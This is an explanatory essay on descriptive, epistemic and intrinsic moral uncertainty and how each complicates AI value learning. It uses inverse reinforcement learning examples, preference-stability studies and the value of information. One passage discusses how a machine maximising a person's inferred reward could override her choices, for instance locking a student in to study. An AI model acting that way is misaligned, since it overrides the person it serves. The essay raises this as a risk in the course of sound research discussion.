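# Descriptive, epistemic and intrinsic moral uncertainty, and why the differences matter for value learning

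## What are the three kinds of moral uncertainty?

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or valuable, rather than about ordinary facts. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) illustrates the difference with two cases about a doctor, Susan. In the first, she does not know which of two conditions her patient has, so she does not know which drug would cure him and which would kill him. In the second, she knows all the medical facts. A man and two chimpanzees have the same illness, and she has one vial of the drug, but she does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or for as much as a man's. A better diagnosis would resolve her uncertainty in the first case but not in the second.

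Most writing on moral uncertainty treats it as a single condition and asks how to act under it. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, argued that the term covers three different conditions. A person has descriptive uncertainty when she doesn't know what her own values are. She has epistemic uncertainty when she doesn't know facts that would change her values. She has intrinsic uncertainty when her values conflict and no further fact could decide between them. Sotala presented this categorisation as very preliminary and asked readers to improve on it. It appeared in a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, which the forum's *Moral Uncertainty* page dates to 30 December 2012.

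### Credence in moral theories

Sotala was reacting to a picture in which a person has several options and sees some merit in more than one moral theory. These might be utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and a rival theory of duties and rights. She has a credence in each theory, which is a degree of belief between zero and one. Each theory also ranks her options by choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing them. She wants to know which option is appropriate, given the rankings and her credences. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is built on these assumptions. MacAskill had earlier stated them formally in his doctoral thesis, where the credences across theories add up to one and obey the standard axioms of probability, so they have the same form as a forecaster's credences in rain and sunshine.

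In the book's first example, Alice has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she has to give the £20 away.

An older example assigns a probability to a moral view. Sotala quotes it in the comments under his post, almost certainly from MacAskill's (2010) thesis, *Moral uncertainty and intertheoretic comparisons of value*. Jo is driving home and finds a large deer in the road that refuses to move. She can take a long detour, which will upset the friends she promised to meet, or she can kill the deer, roll it to the side and drive on. She is pretty sure that non-human animals have no moral value, and therefore that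 she ought to kill it. However, she gives a small but sizable probability to the view that killing a deer matters morally, and on that view it may be about as bad as killing a human. The thesis reports the intuition that Jo ought not to kill the deer, presumably because even a modest chance of doing something so terrible outweighs the inconvenience of the detour.

Everything in that case depends on Jo's small probability, and Sotala objected that nobody had explained what it is a probability of. He had skimmed the thesis before writing his post and found no explanation of what it means to have a degree of belief in an ethical theory, though he allowed that he might have missed one. The thesis does distinguish the degrees of belief a person has from those her evidence justifies. A psychopath who thinks a killing spree is the most moral thing to do ought to revise that belief. This distinction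 separates good credences from bad ones, but it doesn't explain what either kind is about. Sotala wanted someone to first reduce the notion to cognitive algorithms, that is, to describe what goes on in the head of a person who has this kind of doubt, and only then to propose ways of handling it.

The complaint would go too far as a verdict on the whole field. Moral realists, who think there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants, can reply that there is a truth about the deer, that Jo does not know it, and that her credence is her degree of belief in it. (When a commenter made a similar point, Sotala answered that one would still have to unpack what it means for a moral theory to be true.) Philosophers have also noticed the difficulty. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts the assignment of intermediate probabilities to moral propositions among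 the most serious worries for the view that we should treat moral uncertainty more or less like factual uncertainty. The complaint is strongest for readers who are not realists, because if Jo's credence is not in a moral truth, it has to be about something else, most obviously Jo herself.

Sotala pressed the point because people seemed to him to conflate the different senses especially in discussions of "friendly AI", the attempt to design a very capable AI whose actions would be good for people. One approach is value learning, which means building a system that infers what people value instead of giving it a fixed goal. An example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) shows why this is attractive. In it, an AI that learned to make humans smile ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

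The same essay proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together, so far as those wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so in the sense that matters for CEV, Fred wants box B.

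Anyone who builds a value learning system has to decide what it should do when people are unsure what is right, and the answer depends on why they are unsure.

### Sotala's three questions

Sotala pairs each kind of moral uncertainty with a question. For descriptive uncertainty, the question is "What is the most accurate way of describing my values?" He assumes here that the values exist and are reasonably settled. We can put parts of them into words, but we have no conscious access to the mental processes that generate them, so our descriptions may be wrong. His example is someone who feels fairly sure that her moral intuitions come from a mostly consequentialist system, which judges acts by their results, but suspects that deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, would describe parts of her better.

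He says a solution could be a system that somehow extracts the machinery that produced our values, or a moral reasoning system that arrives at the same values by a different process. The second kind of system would not have to resemble a human mind on the inside, but someone would have to check that its values were the same as ours, and it is hard to see what they could check them against except people's judgements.

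The question for epistemic moral uncertainty is "Would I reconsider any of my values if I knew more?" Sotala imagines that we hate eating five-sided fruit and think that everyone who does it belongs in jail. Then we find out that five-sided fruit makes people happier and does them no harm, and we change our minds. The way to resolve this kind of uncertainty is to learn more about the world. We need not have doubted our view of the fruit beforehand, but we did not know whether better information would change it. This uncertainty differs from plain ignorance because most of the facts that a person lacks would not change her values.

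Sotala's question for intrinsic moral uncertainty is "Which axioms should I endorse?", where an axiom is a basic value that does not rest on any other. A person may have to choose between loyalty to a friend and the common good, or between positive utilitarianism, which aims at more happiness, and negative utilitarianism, which aims at less suffering. Sotala thinks the purest form of this doubt closely resembles what LessWrong writers call a wrong question, one for which you cannot even imagine a state of the world that would answer it. People usually respond to a wrong question by no longer asking it, but a person whose basic values conflict cannot do that, because she has to act.

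Sotala explains this doubt as a power struggle between modules in the brain that generate different moral intuitions. A solution would therefore tip the balance towards one of the "mind factions". An argument might do this if it persuaded most parts of the person. Self-modification that removed one faction's influence on her decisions might also work, although Sotala points out that someone who already knew which faction she wanted to expunge would not need the procedure. He does not mention that an argument can be persuasive enough to end the struggle without being a good argument.

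The third solution is of a different type from the other two. A description of someone's values can be accurate or inaccurate, and a belief about five-sided fruit can be true or false. But when the balance between two factions shifts, the person has changed, and Sotala's account gives no standard for judging whether the change was in the right direction.

Two of the three names are easily confused with other uses of the same words. In the philosophical literature, "descriptive" often means "factual". MacAskill and colleagues define moral uncertainty as uncertainty that does not stem from descriptive matters, and they assume "descriptive certainty" through most of their book. Sotala's descriptive uncertainty is about how to describe one's own values, so a person who knows every fact about bed nets can still have it.

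The term "epistemic" is worse, because it already has a well-established meaning in machine learning, where it refers to the part of a model's uncertainty about a prediction that more data would remove. The rest is "aleatoric" uncertainty, which is due to chance and remains. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the measure the field uses for it. In the proof, a hidden bit determines the answer to the question the model faces, but all the training data come from a region where the labels are coin flips unrelated to that bit. No amount of this data helps, so the uncertainty is not epistemic by the definition. The measure classes all of it as epistemic, and a single observation from the right place would remove it. The machine learning term does not concern anyone's values, whereas epistemic moral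 uncertainty is about whether a person would revise what she cares about. Intrinsic moral uncertainty also differs from aleatoric uncertainty, because it is not a form of chance.

### One woman and a plate of fish

A hypothetical example shows how the three kinds differ. Ines comes from a family that has fished for a living for generations, and she has become unsure whether it is right to eat fish.

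Suppose first that she feels disgust when she watches her brothers work on the quay and does not know what she is responding to. It could be the animals' suffering, or it could be the blood and the smell, in which case the disgust may have little to do with morality. This is descriptive moral uncertainty. She lacks an accurate description of something already in her, and marine biology would not help her find one. She might get closer by comparing how she reacts to a fish that died at once but makes a great mess on the table and to a live one that thrashes about in a clean bucket. If only the live fish bothers her, she is more likely responding to suffering.

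Now suppose she has worked out that she objects to suffering, but she does not know whether fish feel pain. If she learned that they do, she would stop eating fish. If she learned that they do not, she would drop her objection and eat with the others. Her uncertainty is epistemic, so to resolve it she needs evidence about the nervous systems of fish, which neither introspection nor more family dinners would provide.

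On the usual view, this second doubt hardly counts as moral uncertainty. MacAskill gives almost the same example, not knowing how far non-human animals feel pain, as a case of empirical uncertainty. He contrasts it with not knowing whether animals deserve moral concern even when all the facts about their biology and psychology are known. Sotala classes the doubt as moral because it affects one of Ines's own moral judgments. Someone who wants to build a machine that acts on her values has reason to follow him, because a machine that took her present objection as final would be acting on an opinion she would give up if she learned one fact.

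In the last version, Ines faces intrinsic moral uncertainty. She knows that fish feel pain, and she knows that she cares about both animal welfare and her family's way of life. Refusing the fish would mean rejecting the work and shared meals that hold her family together. She can already predict the pain to fish and the hurt to her family, but she is still torn and cannot name anything else she would want to find out.

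In all three versions, Ines would say, "I don't know whether it's right to eat fish." We can tell them apart by asking what would resolve her uncertainty. Sotala does not propose this as a test, but it follows from his giving each kind its own solution. *Value uncertainty* (MichaelA, 2020), a later LessWrong post that draws on Sotala's work, also pairs each type of uncertainty about values with ways to resolve it. It also describes the mistake that the test should catch. Dana values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights, and she may spend her time trying to discover which of the two she "really" holds, when she holds both.

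In this test, a doubt counts as ended only if Ines gets an answer. A pill that removed her disgust would stop the first doubt without teaching her what the disgust had been responding to. She may also have several kinds of uncertainty at once, so finding something that would reduce her doubt does not show that it would remove all of it. The third verdict, that her uncertainty is intrinsic, is always provisional. If Ines cannot think of a fact that would decide the matter, that is some evidence that none exists, but people often fail to think of the fact that later changes their minds.

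Alice is assumed to know what her £20 can do, so more information about malaria will not help her. The example doesn't say whether she knows her own values, so her uncertainty may be descriptive, or she may know her values and find that they conflict. A realist would add a third possibility, that there is a truth about what she owes to distant strangers and that learning it would end her uncertainty whatever her values are. Another limit of Sotala's questions is that they have no obvious place for this possibility. One of his first commenters raised the same point and could not say whether such uncertainty would count as epistemic or intrinsic.

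## Can a person's values be worked out from what they say and do?

Descriptive uncertainty seems the easiest of the three kinds to deal with. If a person already has settled values, there is a right answer about what they are, and an observer can try to infer it from her words and actions, much as a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms.

A standard machine learning method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, after economists had worked on nearly the same problem for over a decade. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic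 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### From choices to a reward function

The method starts with a record of what someone chose and what else she could have chosen. It then needs a model of how values produce choices. The usual model assumes that people are noisily rational, so that they tend to pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its reward times a rationality parameter, β:

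P(action) = exp(β × reward of the action) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all available actions

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is large, she picks the best option almost every time. When actions have later consequences, the reward in the formula also includes the rewards she can expect afterwards. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose the option they like best, but that an observer can't see all their reasons, so their choices look random.

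The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. The observer gives each candidate reward function a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that function, and rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives a posterior, an updated probability for each candidate.

In a made-up example, Petra has an exam on Friday. She goes out on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday evening and studies through Thursday night. We compare two hypotheses about what she values. If the grade matters more to her, an evening of study has a reward of 2 and an evening out has a reward of 1. If going out matters more, the rewards are swapped. She says she cares more about the grade, so we give the first hypothesis a prior of 80%. We set β to 1.

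If the grade matters more to her, the probability that she goes out on any given evening is about 0.27. If going out matters more, it is about 0.73. Three evenings out in a row have a probability of 0.019 on the first candidate and 0.391 on the second. Weighting these by the priors and rescaling lowers the probability that she cares more about the grade from 80% to 17%. Thursday's studying raises it to 35%.

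This result depends heavily on β, which we simply chose. With a β of 0.1, the three evenings out would have left the probability at 75%, because someone who chooses almost at random reveals little about what she wants. With a β of 3, the probability would have fallen to about one in 2,000.

The result also depends on the form of the choice model. Most people who have been students would say that Petra cares about the grade and procrastinates. We can model a procrastinator as someone who acts as if going out mattered more until the last night, then gives the grade its full weight. Petra's week then has a probability of 0.286. If we split the original 80% evenly between a Petra who procrastinates and one who doesn't, the same behaviour gives an 85% probability that she cares more about the grade, instead of 35%.

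Alternatively, she might care more about going out but panic on the night before an exam. We can set up this explanation to give her week the same probability, 0.286. Watching more weeks like this one would leave the odds between the panicker and the procrastinator where the prior put them, because both explanations predict such weeks equally well.

### What choices leave open even if people are rational

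Researchers knew in the 1990s that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, even for someone who plans perfectly. Suppose that we change Petra's reward function by adding a bonus whenever she enters a certain state, such as having finished her notes, and subtracting it again when she leaves. More generally, we can choose any function h that assigns a number to each state and define a new reward:

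new reward = old reward + (discount × expected h of the next state) − h of the current state

Over time the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on where she started, which she can't change, so the new reward function leads to exactly the same behaviour as the old one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem for noisily rational behaviour. However rich the data are, they determine the reward for each state and action only up to an adjustment of this kind. Earlier proofs covered a finite number of states and actions, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general spaces, where rewards can also differ freely in situations that occur with probability zero.

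This does no harm when we only want to predict what Petra does in her present circumstances. But the terms cancel only as long as her actions have the same consequences. If her university changes its exam rules, different actions may be best under two reward functions that fitted her past choices equally well. Value learning needs the reward function for new circumstances like these, where nobody has yet seen what the person would choose.

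Rawat and Rust describe several ways to remove the ambiguity. The observer can watch the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which determines her rewards up to a constant. Alternatively, he can assume that he knows the reward of one action in every state, but if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits her behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust also give a trivial reward function that fits any behaviour, the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. This function contains no information beyond how often she takes each action.

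A person's behaviour also depends on their beliefs, which may be unknown. Petra may think, rightly or wrongly, that she remembers best what she reads the night before. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers could infer what servers believed about their own serves, because they could reasonably assume that the servers wanted to win the game. Inferring values in the same way would require knowing the beliefs first. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats behaviour as only partly revealing an agent's whole model of the world, including how it assigns reward.

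Values can also be hard to infer when people are still learning or are responding to one another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose choices become, on average, about as good as the best she could have made. In general, an observer can learn from her behaviour only which action she prefers in each state, not how she ranks the others. Learning more requires an assumption such as noisy rationality, which the paper acknowledges doesn't fit human limits well, since a learner who met it perfectly would have to estimate her own rewards perfectly. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when someone is responding to another player, it can be impossible to recover her exact rewards by watching one fixed pair of strategies.

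### When the person may be irrational

All of these results assume some link between a person's rewards and her choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when that link is also unknown. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns her rewards into actions and includes all her biases. An observer has to infer both from her behaviour. To make this as easy as possible, they assume he already knows what she would do in every situation.

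Even then, every reward function remains possible, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. At the least, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. The table applies this to Petra.

| How she turns values into choices | What she values | What a machine would do to serve that |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally | R: evenings out, and enough marks to pass | Protect her evenings and let her cram |
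| Anti-rationally, always picking what is worst for her | Minus R: evenings at home and a failed exam | Keep her in and make her fail |
| Rationally | Doing whatever she in fact does | Keep her doing exactly the same |
| The same way whatever she values | Nothing | Nothing in particular |

Her friends would say that she wants a good grade and procrastinates, and that reading fits equally well. A machine that acts on the wrong reading can do great harm. The paper measures this harm by regret, which is how much better things could have gone, by the person's real reward function, than they did. Drawing on an earlier theorem, it shows that whatever a machine does, its regret under some reward function it cannot rule out is at least half of the largest regret possible.

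Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help to work out a person's values from her behaviour. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a programmer who has a description of the behaviour needs only a few more lines to write "her reward is 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else", or "she does this whatever the reward". These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the theory that Petra wants to fail but is bad at getting what she wants is about as simple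 as the sensible theory it inverts.

The proofs hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, which seems a mild condition. A stronger claim in the paper, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a realistic account of human bias is very detailed. One experiment found that people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to include how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity does not depend on it. Even if the right explanation were exactly as simple as its opposite, a preference for simple explanations would give us no reason to choose it.

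### Do a few assumptions solve the problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody seriously believes Petra wants to fail, and that people interpret one another all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation or from a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient to work out a person's values.

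Two assumptions rule out the absurd readings. The first, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, excludes the anti-rational Petra. The second, that they care about some outcomes beyond their own actions, excludes the Petra who values nothing and the Petra who values whatever she does. However, we still cannot tell whether Petra is a procrastinator who wants a good grade or a panicker who would rather go out. These are the readings people disagree about in practice, and to choose between them we need a much more specific view of when putting work off is a mistake.

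The paper's evidence suggests that people don't share one such view. It cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and studies of a well-known puzzle about gambles in which people disagreed about the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgements of rationality vary this much, the list of assumptions may have to be long, and someone will have to decide whose to use. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) takes the result to mean that value learning can't avoid ethical questions, because a system needs norms before it can infer anyone's values from behaviour.

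Later work has looked for better sources for the assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between rewards and behaviour from cases where the rewards are already known. This works to the extent that such cases exist and resemble the new ones. We can create them for a robot that fetches objects by telling people what to aim for and then watching them, but for moral values we would need people whose real values we already knew.

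Another approach is to adjust the rationality parameter, β. Companies that train chatbots fit a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and those people have biases. Earlier methods lowered β for whole types of question on which people tend to go wrong, which also discounted the people who got those questions right. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for setting β for each judgement instead. This is a sensible improvement, but someone still has to decide which judgements are biased.

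We could also look inside the person, which is close to Sotala's suggestion that a system might extract the machinery that produced our values. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent beat it, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The reward functions for these two aims are exact opposites here, but her action fits both. If we could read the program she runs, we would see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low.

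This seems to me the most promising solution in principle, but the example makes it look easier than it is because its programs have variable names such as "P_win". The parts of a brain have no such labels, and an observer who adds them is interpreting the person again. Still, the example limits what the theorem shows, since it may be a fact that Petra wants a good grade even if her behaviour alone could never prove it.

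### How steady are people's moral answers?

If we ask Petra what she values, her answer is one more piece of behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework. It is informative if she is sincere and knows her own values, but a person with descriptive uncertainty does not know them. One modest test of self-knowledge is whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran this test by asking people which of two kidney patients should get the only available kidney. The patients were described by features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants, their past drinking or their time on the waiting list. Each participant was asked to judge 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered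 so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

The researchers measured how often each person gave her own more frequent answer to a repeated pair. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people did so about 99% of the time. They departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs in the second study, and about 10% of the time on the one clearly controversial pair in the first. This is a moderate amount of wavering, since someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from her usual answer at most half the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

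Carelessness does not explain these inconsistent answers well. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They were least consistent when a statistical model of their own choices gave the two patients similar priority, so many of these choices were probably close. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one on different days without having changed her values.

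The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people about 74%. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the method, rather than from people changing from day to day. Even models fitted to the choices of an artificial participant that followed one fixed rule agreed only 88% of the time.

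The samples were small, mostly American, and made up of people with no stake in the outcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same group, used a similar design with 404 participants who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. This supports the basic finding, although these participants were also laypeople judging invented patients.

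It also found that some participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, while others kept shifting the weight they gave to different features. Models that predicted a person's choices had an average error 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest, depending on the type of model. For the least steady group, the predictions mostly got worse over time.

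Keswani and colleagues point out that even the orderly pattern has two possible explanations. People who come to rely on a single feature may be tired and making less effort, so a system should ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what they care about by making many choices, so their later answers are the better guide. Even with hundreds of answers from each person, the choices alone did not show which explanation was right. This is the ambiguity between planner and reward again, in real data, and the researchers conclude that future studies should collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

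### Is there a settled set of values to find?

So far we have assumed, as Sotala did in 2012, that a person has reasonably settled values. The kidney studies support this for easy cases, where people gave the same answer nearly every time. For close cases, the studies are also compatible with a common view in psychology that people construct many of their preferences while they are choosing. If so, answering a survey question about how many years of life outweigh a child at home may partly create the trade-off that the survey is meant to measure.

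Researchers who build value learning systems rarely say which view they hold. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

Sotala himself objected to this substitution in a later paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), arguing that the standard concept of preference is insufficient as a definition of human values. He drew instead on research into emotion and on reinforcement learning, where a value function estimates the reward a situation will eventually lead to. He proposed that human values are mental representations with an emotional colouring, which depends on context and encodes the brain's value function. Petra's warm feeling about an evening with friends would then be a kind of learned forecast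 of reward, and it could change as she had better or worse evenings.

This proposal makes descriptive uncertainty harder to resolve. If values are learned and depend on context, a description of Petra's values may be accurate when she is with her friends on Monday but inaccurate when she is alone with her notes on Thursday. There would still be facts about which feelings arise in which contexts and how experience changes them, but these facts would be more complicated than a fixed list of rewards.

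*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that a list of rewards leaves out how values depend on one another. Its example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated and not having flu. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, can record both values but not that she values the vaccination because it prevents flu. This matters when circumstances change. If the vaccine stopped working, Miriam would no longer want it, but a machine that had learned only the two scores would keep arranging for her to get it.

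### Would an accurate description keep people's mistakes?

A complete description of Petra would include her habit of putting off work. If the description assigns the habit to her planner, a machine treats it as a mistake and helps her start earlier. If the description assigns it to her reward function, the machine treats her free evenings as something she wants and protects them. Sotala's first question, how to describe one's values most accurately, does not provide a way to choose between the two. To leave out the errors that Petra would disown, one has to add a standard for what counts as an error.

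A system that attributes too much of people's behaviour to their values will cater to their lapses, as a shopping site does when it treats every late-night purchase as a sincere wish. Attributing too much to mistakes gives the system a reason to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person is less than fully rational, a machine that maximises her inferred reward function can do better by overriding her choices than by respecting them. By that logic, a machine that was sure Petra wanted a good grade might lock her in on Monday evening. They note that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which one would want to appeal to in objecting.

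Asking Petra which of her habits she disowns would often help, since she may readily agree that she procrastinates, but it would not help with a mistake she doesn't know about. If she wants a top grade only because she has misread the admission rules for next year's course, an accurate description of her current values will still include it.

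## Would people change their values if they knew more?

Petra could look up the admission rules, find that she needs only a pass, and stop caring so much about a top grade. Her wish for the grade is a derived value. She holds it because she wants a place on the course and believes that only a top grade will get her one. She may want the place for the sake of something else, such as interesting work, but this chain of reasons has to end in her basic values.

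Many moral judgements are derived too, because they depend on beliefs about what an action does. In Sotala's example, some people want to jail anyone who eats five-sided fruit. Suppose one of them, Vera, objects to eating the fruit because she thinks it is poisonous. Her basic value is that people should not come to harm. If she learns that the fruit is harmless and makes people happier, she will keep that value but no longer want to jail people for eating the fruit.

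The same discovery would have less effect on someone who hated five-sided fruit for its own sake. He might still agree to legalise it because he also cares about other people's happiness, but he would go on hating it. So to predict how a fact will affect someone's values, we need to know which of them are derived, and the person may not know this. Vera could ask herself whether she would still object to the fruit if it were harmless, but her answer would only be a prediction. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) cites research suggesting that people often produce moral reasoning after the fact to justify conclusions they would have reached anyway. Someone who did this would find another objection to the fruit after learning that it was harmless.

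### What is it worth to find out first?

Suppose Vera has to decide whether to allow or ban the fruit. By her values, allowing it is worth +4 if it is harmless and −6 if it is harmful, and banning it is worth 0 either way. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it is harmful. The table multiplies each value by the probability of the corresponding case.

| | Harmless (30%) | Harmful (70%) | Total |
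|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1.2 | −4.2 | −3 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each case | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

If she decides now, she has to choose one row, so she bans the fruit and gets 0. If she can learn the truth first, she allows the fruit if it is harmless and bans it if it is not, which is worth 1.2 on average. The chance to find out is therefore worth 1.2 to her, even though she will probably learn that she was right to want a ban.

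The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, free information cannot lower the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The table illustrates the idea of the proof, since no row's total can exceed the sum of the best entries in each column when no entry is larger than the best one in its column. Others had the idea earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds it in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had written an unpublished note on it.

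Information is worth something only if it might change the decision. Suppose Vera can't learn the truth but can commission a free study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the fruit is harmful. If the study finds the fruit harmless, the probability that it is harmless rises from 30% to 63%, which is just enough to make allowing it the better choice. The study is worth 0.12. If it were right only 75% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because she would ban the fruit whatever the result.

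The theorem also depends on several conditions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Finding out must not change the thing in question. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. The person must also expect to draw the right conclusions from what she learns and then to choose well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, or a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option.

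Acquiring information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond, according to a 1971 result cited in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025). For example, if everyone could find out whose house would burn down next year, nobody could buy fire insurance.

London and Mohseni point out that the theorem also assumes the person's values are already settled, which matters more for Vera than these exceptions do. The +4 and −6 come from her basic values, and the calculation uses the same numbers before and after she learns the truth. Suppose she can learn it only by spending a year with the growers, and she knows she would come back so fond of the fruit that she would allow it even if it were harmful. By her present values, the trip is worth −3, so she should stay at home and ban the fruit. After the trip, she might consider it the best thing she ever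 did, and the theorem does not determine which set of values she should use.

### Experiences that change the person

*Value uncertainty*, the LessWrong post that describes Dana's conflict, also discusses uncertainty about what someone's values would be if her knowledge improved. It divides the possible improvements into new facts, new experiences and better ontologies (accounts of what kinds of things exist). In its example of a new fact, which is much like the fruit example, Betty does not care about the wellbeing of octopuses, but she would if she learned more about their nervous systems and behaviour.

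Its example of a new experience is Alan, who refuses refried beans because they look like sewage, though he would like them if he tried them. This is still close to learning a fact, because Alan already wants food that tastes good and is wrong about how the beans taste. A friend whose taste he trusts could tell him the same thing.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences for which this does not work, such as having a child or, in an imaginary case, becoming a vampire. She describes two ways in which such an experience can transform someone. It may teach her what something is like when she could not have learned this any other way, and it may change what she cares about most. If it does both, she can't fill in a table like Vera's, because she does not know beforehand how good the outcome would be for her, and her later self may score it by different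 values.

She could ask people who have already made the choice. If nearly all new vampires are glad they did it, that seems to be good evidence that she would be glad too. But they are judging by vampire values, and she is trying to decide whether to acquire those values. Paul suggests that people can make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be. Wanting to discover this gives someone a reason to have a child even if she can't predict how it will go, but it doesn't show that her new values are better than her old ones.

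This seriously complicates Sotala's question about epistemic moral uncertainty. Someone who takes heroin learns what it is like and may then want it more than anything else, but few people would say she has found out what is worth wanting. Her values changed partly because of what she learned and partly because of what the drug did to her. An account of epistemic moral uncertainty has to separate these two causes, which is hard when the only way to get the knowledge is to have the experience.

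### When the thing someone values turns out not to exist

New knowledge can also lead someone to abandon the concept they used to express a value. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper about artificial agents. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, it can no longer use the goal to decide what to do.

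Wei Dai's 2012 LessWrong post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* illustrated the problem with a robot that collects spare change around a house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins. When a prankster replaces it with a model based on particle physics, the robot stops working because its goal is about coins and the new model contains only particles. Dai suspected that people face the same problem when they try to fit ideas such as selfishness or pleasure into a scientific account of the world.

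Often the repair is easy. People once thought heat was a fluid, and learning that it is the motion of particles gave them no reason to question whether to keep liking warm rooms. In other cases, several repairs are possible and they lead to different choices. *Value uncertainty* gives the example of Cameron, who cares about the wellbeing of his future self but then accepts that people do not fundamentally keep the same identity over time. He could transfer his concern to whoever will have his memories, or to whoever will have his body. He could also care about later stages of himself to the extent that they resemble him now, or stop giving his own future any special weight.

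This explains why Sotala described ontological crises as hybrids, mostly intrinsic moral uncertainty with some epistemic uncertainty. Cameron's crisis has an epistemic part because it began when he learned something, and before that he could have wondered whether such a discovery would change his values. But he learned only that his old concern does not fit the world. He could know everything about brains and memory and still be torn about which of the new concerns to adopt.

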